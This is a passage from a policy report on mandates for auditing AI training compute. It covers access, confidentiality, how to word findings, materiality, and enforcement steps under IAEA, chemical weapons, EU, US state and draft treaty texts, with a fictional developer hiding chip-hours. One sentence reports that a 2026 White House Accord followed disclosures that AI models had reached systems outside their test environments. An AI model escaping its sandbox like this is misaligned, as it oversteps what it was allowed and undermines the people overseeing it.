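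The reply is therefore strongest for counting chips. Checking what the chips did is harder, because re-running even one segment requires the model, the code and some of the data. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that limiting what an auditor may publish can sometimes replace limiting what it may see. That worked because Anthropic trusted METR with sensitive internal data. The United States and China lack that trust, so they would also need stricter limits on access.

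The auditor also has secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current external evaluation methods do particularly little to protect evaluators' privacy. If a developer learned which segments or serial numbers the auditor would check next, it could prepare those and neglect the rest.

### The clauses a mandate needs

An audit mandate has to settle these questions before the work starts, because afterwards each side will know which answer favours it. The mandate needs at least eight clauses.

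| Clause | What it should settle | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which runs, chips and owners count, and how to add up their compute | A developer can argue that a disputed run was never covered |
| Access | Which sites, records and people the auditor may reach, and who selects them | The developer shows the auditor only what it chooses |
| Staff | Skills, pay, length of service, and who may reject an inspector | Posts stay empty, or the host rejects one inspector after another |
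| Funding | Who pays, how much, and for how many years ahead | The audited party can weaken the auditor by delaying payment |
| Confidentiality | Who may see each kind of information, and which redactions are allowed | Companies withhold data for fear of leaks, or redact whatever embarrasses them |
| Reporting | Who receives the report, by when, and what the auditor may publish | A report can arrive too late to matter, or stay in a drawer |
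| Term and renewal | When the mandate ends, who renews it, and what happens if nobody decides | The audited parties can end the audit by failing to agree |
| Refused access | How long a party has to comply, and what follows if it does not | A party with something to hide can refuse at no cost |

The access clause should cover interviews as well as documents. Chiodo says an auditor given a million documents is no better off than one given none, because it needs people who can explain them. According to NDTV, METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

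Staffing would be expensive. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't check work that nobody on it understands. METR has already struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 300 engineers would cost a secretariat $39 million a year at the top of the inspectors' range and $150 million at the bottom of the companies' range. The higher figure is only about a quarter of what 20,000 H100s would have cost in 2025. Limits on how long inspectors can serve make recruitment harder. Chemical weapons inspectors have to leave after seven years,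 which protects their independence but drives experienced people out.

The mandate's confidentiality clause could borrow from METR (2026), which sorts information into six levels, from public to accessible only to a small internal group. A compute audit might publish its conclusion, give the council the total FLOP, and keep code and data with the inspectors who checked them. The clause should let the auditor disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. METR disclosed both in its assessment, so readers can judge how far they are relying on its word.

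The mandate should let the auditor revise its methods without having to renew its term. The procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely lasted since 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, so an AI inspectorate would need to revise its procedures continually. If the auditor itself needed renewal that often, the parties would have frequent chances to end an inconvenient audit. Russia ended the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea this way. It vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. A mandate that continues unless a majority votes to end it would avoid this problem.

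The MIRI draft sets strict consequences for refused access in two cases. If a state does not give the agency enough access to the data for a proposed run, the agency can forbid the run. If the agency cannot confirm that chips in a declared facility are complying, the operator must switch them off. Refusing access therefore delays the developer, which gives it a reason to cooperate. The draft is less clear about suspected secret sites. If the host misses the 24-hour deadline for opening such a site, the article on challenge inspections sets no automatic consequence and leaves the response to the general rules on disputes.

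A refusal is also ambiguous evidence, because honest states have secrets too. Suppose 5% of the sites that inspectors ask to visit contain a violation, and that violators refuse 80% of the time while honest hosts refuse 10% of the time. Then only 30% of refusals come from violators. If managed access reassured honest hosts enough that they refused only 1% of the time, the figure would rise to 81%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the confidentiality clause affects the refusal clause, since a refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when the mandate protects legitimate secrets better.

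## Reaching findings and writing the first report

After the checks, the auditor has to decide what the results mean. This is hardest in the first report, because the auditor has no earlier verified figures to compare with the declaration.

In nuclear inspections, a state sends the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material its agreement covers. The IAEA builds a single inventory from this report and updates it from later reports and inspections (IAEA safeguards glossary, 2022). A compute auditor would do the same with the first register of chips.

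Mistakes in this baseline can last for years. Suppose a state leaves 20,000 chips off its first register and the auditor misses it. If later checks cover only purchases, sales and scrapping since then, those checks will not reveal the omission. If the auditor does find the chips in the third year, an honest omission will look like concealment. The first report is therefore the best time to correct errors, and there will probably be many. For example, two companies may both declare the same rented chips, or a developer may leave out the hours it spent on failed starts.

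With only one report, the auditor also has no trend to examine, so it cannot tell whether a gap comes from a faulty meter or undeclared work. If a power meter always reads 2% too high, a similar gap will appear in every later report, and the auditor can then look for a faulty meter.

### Four possible findings

| Finding | What it means | Closest IAEA equivalent | Closest financial audit opinion |
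|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The evidence fits the declaration within the stated error | Conclusion that material "remained in peaceful activities" | Clean opinion |
| Inconsistent | The evidence conflicts with the declaration by more than the stated error | Unresolved discrepancy | Qualified or adverse opinion |
| Unable to verify | The auditor lacks the evidence to decide | No conclusion | Disclaimer of opinion |
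| In breach | A party has failed to meet a specific obligation | Non-compliance, as decided by the Board of Governors | None, since courts and regulators decide |

A finding of "consistent" should state what it covers. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 92 states with comprehensive agreements, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. A compute auditor would have to make the same distinction, because re-running segments of a declared run provides no evidence about hidden data centres.

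A finding of "inconsistent" does not mean that anyone cheated, and the IAEA first looks for an innocent explanation when records conflict. It treats a significant difference in inventory as a possible "anomaly", a term it also uses when a state denies access. A compute audit would do better to distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, since a party can resolve a conflict by explaining it but can fill a gap only by giving access.

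A finding of breach should name the obligation that was breached. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) distinguishes primary obligations, such as not using chemical weapons, from secondary ones, such as supplying information on time. A state that trains a prohibited model and a state that files its chip register two weeks late are both in breach, and readers who see only the word "breach" may assume the more serious violation.

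### When the auditor cannot verify

If governments treat "unable to verify" as innocence, a cheat can avoid a worse finding by blocking access. If they treat it as guilt, they will punish some parties for problems those parties did not cause.

The IAEA's recent work includes both kinds of case. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) attributes the IAEA's inability to reach a conclusion about material at several Iranian sites to Iran's lack of cooperation. The IAEA also could not verify some of Ukraine's material, but the EU attributed this to conditions outside Ukraine's control, and the IAEA found no sign of a proliferation concern. For another 15 states, the IAEA drew no conclusion for 2024 because an outdated protocol limits what it can check, which is a fault in the mandate.

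The auditor should therefore give the reason along with the finding. If a party refused access, the other governments can press for it. If the party could not provide the evidence, those governments can offer help, and if the mandate is too narrow, they can amend it. Dunworth points out that most states pose no security risk to weapons treaties and that some need technical or legal help to comply. Similarly, a small country with one data centre may not have anyone who can produce the required logs.

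An auditor that does not know whether a violation occurred would be clearer if it said so directly and explained why it does not know. In November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The double negative is accurate, but a hurried reader could take it as an accusation.

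### How much one alarm proves

Suppose 5% of audited parties are in breach. A check raises an alarm for 90% of those in breach and, wrongly, for 5% of honest parties. The chance that an alarm reflects a real breach is:

P = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

In 2,000 audits, the check would flag 90 of the 100 parties in breach and 95 of the 1,900 honest ones. If a second check also flags a party, how much that strengthens the evidence of a breach depends on whether the two checks can fail for the same reason.

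| Alarms | Parties in breach | Honest parties | Chance of a real breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| Two independent checks | 81 | about 5 | 94% |
| Two checks, where half the honest parties that fail one also fail the other | 81 | about 48 | 63% |
| Two checks that always give the same result | 90 | 95 | 49% |

Two checks can easily share a fault. An auditor might estimate a run's FLOP from chip-hours and again from electricity use, but assume the wrong number format both times. The IAEA's glossary notes that repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, so the second check should use different evidence. After an alarm based on power use, for instance, the auditor would learn more from re-running segments of the training run than from reading another meter.

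The auditor could also make the check less sensitive. The IAEA generally sets a low false alarm rate, such as 1%. In the chip balance described earlier, an auditor who accepted a 5% false alarm rate would catch a state hiding 40,000 chips about 91% of the time. Lowering the rate to 1% would mean that about 80% of alarms were real, but the auditor would catch the state only 74% of the time.

The starting figure of 5% is a guess, and in an agreement between two rivals each government will make its own. After one alarm, a government that had put the chance of cheating at 30% before the check would raise it to 89%, while one that had started at 1% would raise it to only 15%. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same report. The auditor should therefore publish the detection and false alarm rates of its checks, so that each reader can work out how much to change their own estimate.

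### Materiality and levels of assurance

Financial auditors look for material misstatements and do not report every error. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit, so for a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million, errors above $10 million would be material. A smaller error can still be material if it hides a bribe or turns a loss into a profit.

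It makes more sense to judge unexplained training compute by what someone could do with it than as a percentage, because a small share of a very large run can exceed the limit for a whole run. If an agreement prohibits undeclared runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a gap is material once it is large enough for such a run, which is about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

The IAEA takes a similar approach. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could make a nuclear bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kg. When the IAEA asks states about shipments that do not match, it leaves out amounts below about 0.002 of that unit, or 16 grams of plutonium. A compute auditor could not be nearly that strict, because the same fraction of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 1,400 H100-hours, which a site with 20,000 H100s uses in four minutes.

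A developer could also keep each gap below the materiality limit. Ten sites with 600,000 unexplained hours each would together have enough compute for a run of 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The auditor should therefore add up the gaps across sites and reporting periods, as the IAEA does with successive nuclear material balances.

Materiality concerns the size of an error, while assurance concerns how likely the auditor was to find it. In a full financial audit, the auditor gives "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, and states that, in its opinion, the accounts are fairly presented. In a limited review, the auditor mostly asks questions and looks for odd figures, then reports that nothing came to its attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of AI companies.

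The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90% when it samples nuclear material. If 1% of a training run's segments were false, those levels would require 23, 69 or 230 random checks, assuming that checking a false segment always exposes it. An auditor that made 23 checks and one that made 230 could both truthfully report finding nothing wrong, so readers need to know the number of checks to judge how strong the evidence is.

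### Who decides that a party is in breach

At the IAEA, technical staff establish the facts, and the Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether a state is in non-compliance. In June 2025, the IAEA's Director General concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, but said the agency was "not in a position to determine" whether the material was still outside inspection. The Board made the formal finding of non-compliance that month and reported Iran to the United Nations in September 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

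A technical body could both establish the facts and decide whether they amount to a breach. It would be quicker than a political council and less likely to favour allies, but governments might not accept a legal judgment from engineers on a matter of national security. They might also press the engineers to soften the facts, knowing that a finding of breach would follow automatically. A political council has more authority to accuse a state, but its members may vote with their allies. In the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, a veto over such findings would let the United States or China block any finding against itself.

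It seems better to divide the decision as the IAEA does, provided the council cannot suppress the facts. The auditor could send its factual findings to every party, whether or not the council acts on them. It could also rule by itself on simple breaches, such as a late register, because they require little judgement.

The mandate can also narrow the council's discretion. In the agreement Daley describes in War on the Rocks, the parties would settle in advance what counts as a significant breach. Dunworth notes that the international system has no supreme body with authority to impose sanctions for non-compliance, so states have to devise a procedure for each treaty.

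### Who sees the report

The audited party should see a draft before the report is issued, because it may be able to explain a discrepancy quickly. The IAEA sends states a preliminary statement after each inspection, usually within 60 days, and sends its formal conclusions separately. Its reports can also include the state's side. For example, a June 2026 report on Iran describes the agency's warning letter and then Iran's reply (IAEA, 2026).

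The developer's right to reply to a draft report should not let it edit the findings. The draft could also show a developer that is cheating what evidence the auditor has and what is missing, so the auditor should copy the logs and record the serial numbers before sending it.

The report should also record disagreements among the auditor's staff. If two analysts disagree about utilisation, for example, a compromise figure would hide the gap between their estimates of the run's compute. An accused party will quote any dissent in its favour, so the report should state how many staff hold each view.

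Most regimes would probably need a confidential version for governments and a shorter public one. At the IAEA, publication is a separate step. In June 2026, Australia asked for the annual safeguards statement and its background to be made public (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026).

Confidential versions may not stay confidential. The IAEA circulated a restricted report on Iran on 13 November 2026, and journalists saw it the same day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Iranian news site Tabnak then published what it presented as the full text in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), commenting that the report does not in itself prove diversion to weapons. If the auditor releases a public version at the same time as the confidential one, whoever leaks the confidential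 version has less control over how people first understand the findings.

Publishing a finding makes it harder for a council to ignore. It also lets outside experts check the reasoning and informs countries that have no seat on the council but would share the risk from a dangerous model. Dunworth counts public naming and shaming among the stronger ways to induce compliance.

The main argument for restriction is Daley's point that even narrow data can reveal secrets. Governments may also fear that a published list of sites would help an attacker. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in The Business Times, reports that military action against Iran followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. The findings may not have caused the attacks, but the sequence could still make other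 states wary of inspectors.

These arguments are compatible if the public version includes the finding, the reason for it, the level of assurance and the party's reply, but leaves out locations and detailed logs. The auditor should not publish unconfirmed alarms, because more than half of them would be false under the figures used above.

### A model first report

Suppose a fictional company, Northmere, declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 20,000 H100s. It reports 70.1 million chip-hours and no other work at the site during the 160 days the audit covers. The site's electricity use suggests 74.1 million. At 40% utilisation, the extra 4 million hours would be enough for 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The mandate requires developers to declare every run above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the materiality limit is 700,000 chip-hours.

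The report could have seven parts:

1. **Scope:** the declared run and the chips at this site. The auditor did not search for other sites.
2. **Declaration:** Northmere's figures for chips, dates, utilisation and FLOP.
3. **Checks:** a count of the chips, a comparison with electricity use and 230 re-run segments, all of which matched. If 1% of the segments had been false, the auditor would have had a 90% chance of finding at least one.
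4. **Discrepancy:** the 4 million chip-hours, the materiality limit and the likely error in each measurement.
5. **Finding:** the conclusion and the reason for it.
6. **Responses:** Northmere's reply and any dissent among the auditor's staff.
7. **Omissions:** the kinds of information withheld from this version, and whether the finding depends on them.

To investigate the discrepancy, the auditor asks for the job logs and for records from the chips' activity counters, which measure total working time to within about 200,000 hours. The finding depends on these records. The auditor would issue any of the first three wordings below, and the council would adopt the last on the auditor's evidence.

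| Finding | Wording |
|---|---|
| Consistent | "Northmere's corrected declaration is consistent with the evidence. The company had left out 3.8 million chip-hours of failed starts and repeated work. The remaining 200,000 hours are within measurement error and below the materiality limit." |
| Inconsistent | "Northmere's declaration is inconsistent with the evidence. The counters confirm 4 million undeclared chip-hours. Northmere attributes them to equipment tests, but its test records cover only 1 million. The auditor does not know what the chips did for the other 3 million." |
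| Unable to verify | "The auditor is unable to verify Northmere's declaration. Electricity use suggests 4 million undeclared chip-hours, but a change in cooling could also explain it. Northmere deleted the counter records and job logs under its 30-day storage rule before the audit began. The auditor does not know whether the extra hours exist." |
| In breach | "Northmere is in breach of its duty to declare every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Its logs and checkpoints show that it used 3.5 million undeclared chip-hours to train a second model with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Northmere accepts these facts but argues that the work was part of the declared run. The council rejects this because the second model had different parameters and training data." |

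## What existing mandates and drafts say about the steps after a report

If an auditor finds that Northmere trained an undeclared model, somebody has to decide what the company must do about it and by when. A complete mandate would specify who receives and judges the report, set a deadline for correcting the violation, provide for a second inspection to confirm the correction, and define the sanction and the right of appeal.

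The table applies these six points to the closest existing texts. The oldest are the IAEA Statute, signed in 1956, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The MIRI draft appears twice, in its web version and in the bilateral version run by the United States and China.

| Text | Who receives the report | Who judges it | Deadline to correct | Second inspection | Sanction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
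| White House Accord | A committee of the company's board | The same committee | None | None | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | The state and the public, from the developer itself | Courts, if the Attorney General sues | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Through the courts |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state and the public, from the developer itself | Courts, if the Attorney General sues | None | None | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | Through the courts |
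| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission | No fixed period | The Commission can evaluate again | Recall of the model; fines up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher | EU Court of Justice |
| MIRI draft, web version | The Executive Council | The Council, by majority | None | The Council can add monitoring | Loss of chips, sanctions, "protective actions" | None |
| MIRI draft, bilateral version | The United States and China | Both, by consensus | None | The Council can add monitoring | The same as in the web version | None |
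| IAEA Statute | The Director General, then the Board of Governors | The Board | "Forthwith", then "a reasonable time" | None specified | Loss of assistance or membership rights; report to the UN | International Court of Justice, on the Statute's meaning |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All member states | The Executive Council, then the full conference | Set by the Council in each case | None specified | Loss of rights, collective measures, referral to the UN | International Court of Justice, if both sides agree |

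Under the two state laws, the process ends with the report, because developers publish their own documents and no official has to rule on what they reveal. The Accord, the IAEA Statute and both versions of the MIRI draft specify which body acts next but give it no fixed deadline. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can set deadlines during the process.

The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to specifying both a deadline and which body handles a case next. But its fixed deadlines are for answering questions about a suspected violation. None of the texts in the table sets a number of days for correcting a violation.

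### When the report goes to the company's own board

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

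The Accord has four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, especially around cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent board committee then receives the reports and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

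The Accord contains nothing else about what follows an auditor's report. The National Law Review, a legal news site, notes that the Accord does not prescribe what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. No federal agency supervises compliance, and there are no penalties. Companies do not have to publish the reports, so outsiders might never find out if a committee ignored a bad one.

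A board committee has some advantages over a regulator. It can meet the same day, and a board can order managers to stop a training run without going to court. The National Law Review describes the committee as potentially significant because a company may want to release a model before resolving the risks found in testing. The committee puts those risks in front of people whose job is to oversee management. But the directors also have to consider what a delay would cost the company, and if they decide the cost is too high, the Accord gives the auditor nobody else to turn to.

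Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that an evaluator must be free to stand behind its evidence when a developer disputes a finding. The developer then decides whether to do more tests, correct the problem or restrict the model's release. Desai mostly proposes standards for auditors, such as minimum qualifications and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and could benefit from such standards. They would make the report more reliable, but the developer would still decide how to respond.

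The companies could fill some of these gaps themselves. They have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could include a deadline for responding to an auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord currently has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore receive very different reports about similar faults.

On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set the first dates for putting the Accord into practice, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

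None of these dates is for a first audit report or for acting on one. The January meeting will probably come too early to consider a full audit. An auditor who started on 31 December and needed the eleven weeks METR had at Anthropic would finish around 18 March, more than six weeks after the committee's deadline. A company that already has outside evaluators at work, as Anthropic does, could have something to discuss sooner. The committee could also meet the January date by checking only that the company has hired an auditor and written its standards.

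### What state laws add

California's SB 53 gives the state more power than the Accord does, though mainly over disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside assessors, but it need not commission an audit. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk.

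The Attorney General can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation. That is about what 32 H100s cost in 2025, and less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough for these duties to apply. A single penalty would therefore do little to deter a company that expected to gain from ignoring a report.

The law could still make follow-up enforceable, because a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework violates the law. If a developer's framework promised to fix the problems an auditor found, with a 30-day deadline, the Attorney General could sue if the developer missed it. But the developer chooses whether to make that promise, and it can change the framework later as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

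New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows larger penalties for repeated violations. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). They say California still has to decide, among other things, how to triage information about incidents. Until it does, a developer could report a serious incident on time without knowing what officials will do with the report.

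Two other California bills deal with auditors more directly. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let private organisations certify AI models under state supervision and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. An organisation could withdraw its certificate from a model that no longer met its standards, which would give the developer a financial reason to fix the problem. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct by them, but it would not require developers to act on auditors' reports.

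### Who has to judge the findings

Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and can make any commitments the developer offers binding.

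These powers cover nearly every step after a report, but the Act does not require the Commission to use them, even if the Commission's own experts deliver an alarming evaluation. This discretion is helpful when an alarm turns out to be false, but it also means a developer with strong political support could try to persuade the Commission to wait.

The IAEA Statute leaves less discretion, at least on paper. Under Article XII.C, inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board must call on the state to remedy any non-compliance it finds. It must also report the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* breaks this process into steps and points out that the last three can happen in sequence or at the same time.

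New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* argues that the words "shall report" in the IAEA Statute make reporting to the Security Council mandatory. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, agrees. But the duty arises only once the Board finds non-compliance, and the Statute sets no deadline for that finding, so a reluctant Board can avoid reporting by not making it. VCDNP counted only six cases of non-compliance up to 2022.

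The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it harder to ignore a report. Under Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Director-General must promptly send the final report of a challenge inspection to every member state. The report covers the facts found and how far the inspected state cooperated. The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection can add assessments, which also go to all members. Every member would therefore know the findings even if the Executive Council did nothing.

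The Council must review the report as soon as it arrives and address any concerns about whether a violation occurred and whether the inspection request was proper. If the request was abusive, the Council considers whether the requesting state should pay some of the costs. This discourages frivolous accusations, but it could also deter a small country with a real suspicion and weak evidence.

Neither the accused state nor its accuser can vote on whether to stop a challenge inspection before it begins. Article IX does not repeat that exclusion for the review after the inspection, in which both states have a right to participate. A conflict of interest matters at least as much in the review, because the Council is deciding whether the accused state broke the rules.

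Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, the dispute procedure starts when a member state notifies the accused state, the Director-General and the Executive Council of a complaint. If the reply does not satisfy the complaining state, it can ask the Council to help settle the matter. The Council may have the technical staff gather documents, hold closed sessions with experts and recommend a solution.

This procedure suits a dispute between governments better than an auditor's report, because Article XI does not require the Council to open a case when the agency's own inspectors find a violation. Another part of the web version partly addresses this. If the agency decides that a declared run breaks the treaty, it must give all members enough information to judge for themselves, and one of them could then complain. But, as with challenge inspections, states may be unwilling to accuse a great power.

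In the bilateral version, the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, unfiltered, and each government runs its own verification effort. Both would probably know about a violation quickly, but either could veto a ruling against itself. A third country would have no vote and no appeal if the two agreed that it had broken the rules.

### How long each step can take

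A deadline that works for chemical weapons may be too long for AI training. The next table converts periods from the international texts, and one from the IAEA's recent practice, into training compute. It assumes that 20,000 H100s run at 40% utilisation throughout.

| Period | What happens in that time | Possible training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | Under the MIRI draft, the accused state acknowledges a complaint | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
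| 5 days | Under the MIRI draft, it explains the situation | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 12 days | Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an explanation reaches the complaining state through the Council | 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60 days | Under the Convention, an unresolved doubt entitles that state to request a special session of all members | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 454 days | The IAEA Board moves from its finding on Iran to its report to the Security Council | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

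The site would reach the MIRI draft's compute limit for a training run just before the accused state has to acknowledge the complaint. By the time the state has to explain itself, the site could have trained a model with more than three times that limit.

The MIRI draft halves the Convention's 10-day limit for clarifications and suggests that even five days may be too long. The commentary on the bilateral version expresses hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade members to wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But the deadlines in Article XI apply only to the accused state's reply. The Council has no deadline for its ruling, so a member could wait five days for an unconvincing explanation and then not know how much longer the Council will take.

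The web version's 24-hour voting procedure may not help, because it refers to accepting or rejecting "changes" to technical rules and does not clearly cover a ruling on a violation.

Article XI also does not let anyone order a suspected site to stop work while the Council considers the case. Under other parts of the draft, the agency can pause a training run or have chips switched off at declared sites. A government that discovers a forbidden run in its territory also has to halt it, but a government that disputes the accusation will claim that it has discovered nothing. For a suspected secret site, the Council would first need to rule or approve an inspection.

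Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can question another state through the Executive Council. The Council has up to 24 hours to forward the question, the accused state has 10 days to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to return the answer. If the complaining state finds the answer inadequate, the Council can appoint experts to examine the evidence. The complaining state can ask for a special session of all members after 60 days, or earlier if it thinks the matter is urgent. The same timetable would be risky in an AI agreement, because a developer could finish a large run in that time and copy the model to another site, and stopping the original chips would then no longer correct the violation.

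The IAEA Statute sets no numerical deadlines for these steps. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation "forthwith" and can impose certain penalties if the state does not fully do so "within a reasonable time", but the Statute defines neither term. The 454 days in the table run from 12 June 2025, the date The Express Tribune (2026) gives for the finding on Iran, to 9 September 2026, the date bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) gives for the Board's report.

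When the European Commission asks a developer for information or access to a model, it must set a deadline, but it can choose the length. For example, it could allow two days for an urgent request and two months for a large set of documents. Article 93, on corrective measures, sets no time limit. This flexibility suits an authority that wants to move quickly, but a company or a foreign government cannot know in advance how long a case will last.

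### Checking corrections, penalties and appeals

None of the international texts makes a second inspection automatic. If a council orders a developer to delete a forbidden model and the developer reports that it has done so, somebody should still check, because the developer could have kept a copy.

Existing mandates and drafts leave ways to arrange a follow-up check. IAEA inspectors have continuing access to the places and records that an agreement covers, so they can look for signs that a state has corrected the problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state could request another challenge inspection. The MIRI draft would let its Council require additional monitoring. In each case, however, someone has to decide to go back, and the accused state's allies may argue that its assurances are enough.

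The IAEA's Board can penalize a state by suspending assistance and calling for the return of nuclear materials and equipment. Under Article XIX, the General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority, if the Board recommends it. These measures would hurt a country that relies on the agency for technical help, but a country with its own nuclear industry could probably manage without that help. The Board can apply more pressure by reporting the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

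A compute agency would have even less to withhold from the United States or China, which can develop AI without its assistance. The MIRI draft therefore lets the Council require a violator to give up AI hardware. The Council can also call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military force. Taking the chips would limit what the violator could train next and would be less dangerous than an attack. But the violator has to hand them over, and Article XI does not set a deadline or specify who would collect them.

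The MIRI draft also does not match the penalty to the violation. The same list of measures applies to a secret training run and to an official who reveals a whistleblower's identity. The draft borrows parts of Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention but leaves out most of its gradation. Under that article, the conference of member states can restrict the rights of a state that misses the Council's deadline. It can recommend collective measures if the violation could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, and it must refer especially grave cases to the UN.

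Fines under the EU AI Act vary with the size of the company. A developer with €50 billion in annual worldwide turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion for ignoring a measure the Commission had requested, and could also be fined for refusing access to a model or supplying misleading information. Under the Accord, a company that turned its auditor away would break a promise but would not owe any money.

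Appeals matter because auditors and councils make mistakes. The European Commission must share its preliminary findings with a developer and let it respond before imposing a fine. The EU Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In California and New York, the Attorney General must persuade a court to impose a penalty, so the company can contest the evidence before it pays.

States have weaker rights of appeal. Article XVII of the IAEA Statute refers unresolved disputes about the Statute's interpretation or application to the International Court of Justice, unless the parties agree on another method. A state could use this to challenge the legal basis of a finding, but could not easily use it to have a court re-examine the inspectors' measurements. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows disputes to go to the Court, but only if both sides agree.

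Article XI of the MIRI draft provides no appeal. The web version does let a member state appeal if the agency takes too long to approve a training run. A developer waiting for permission would therefore have a clearer remedy than a country that the Council had wrongly ordered to give up its chips. The drafters may have feared that an accused state would use appeals to gain time, a reasonable worry given how much it could train in a few days. But a state that expects no fair hearing has less reason to join, or to comply with an order it thinks is mistaken.

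### The case for leaving the steps open

Some of these omissions may be deliberate, and there are good arguments for them. The National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful for longer than detailed technical rules. The same could be true of rules on follow-up. A deadline suitable for correcting a missing log could be far too short for replacing a faulty monitoring system in ten data centres, and far too long for stopping a dangerous run.

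Singer and colleagues describe a related dilemma for legislators. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may expose the public to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to resolve this by first collecting evidence that can improve later laws. On this view, it makes sense to see what the first reports contain before deciding what should follow them.

The MIRI drafters defend their omissions by pointing to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. They would similarly put many details in annexes. Deadlines in an annex would be easier to shorten as training gets faster. Under the web version, the conference of member states can revise an annex if the Council recommends it, whereas a single member's objection can stop a change to the main text. However, the drafters have not written the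 annex for Article XI, which would need to be in place before the first dispute.

These arguments support keeping methods and time limits flexible more than they support leaving out who is responsible. A rule that a named official must answer an auditor's report does not become outdated when chips improve, and a general duty to respond still lets that official give a company more time to solve a difficult problem.

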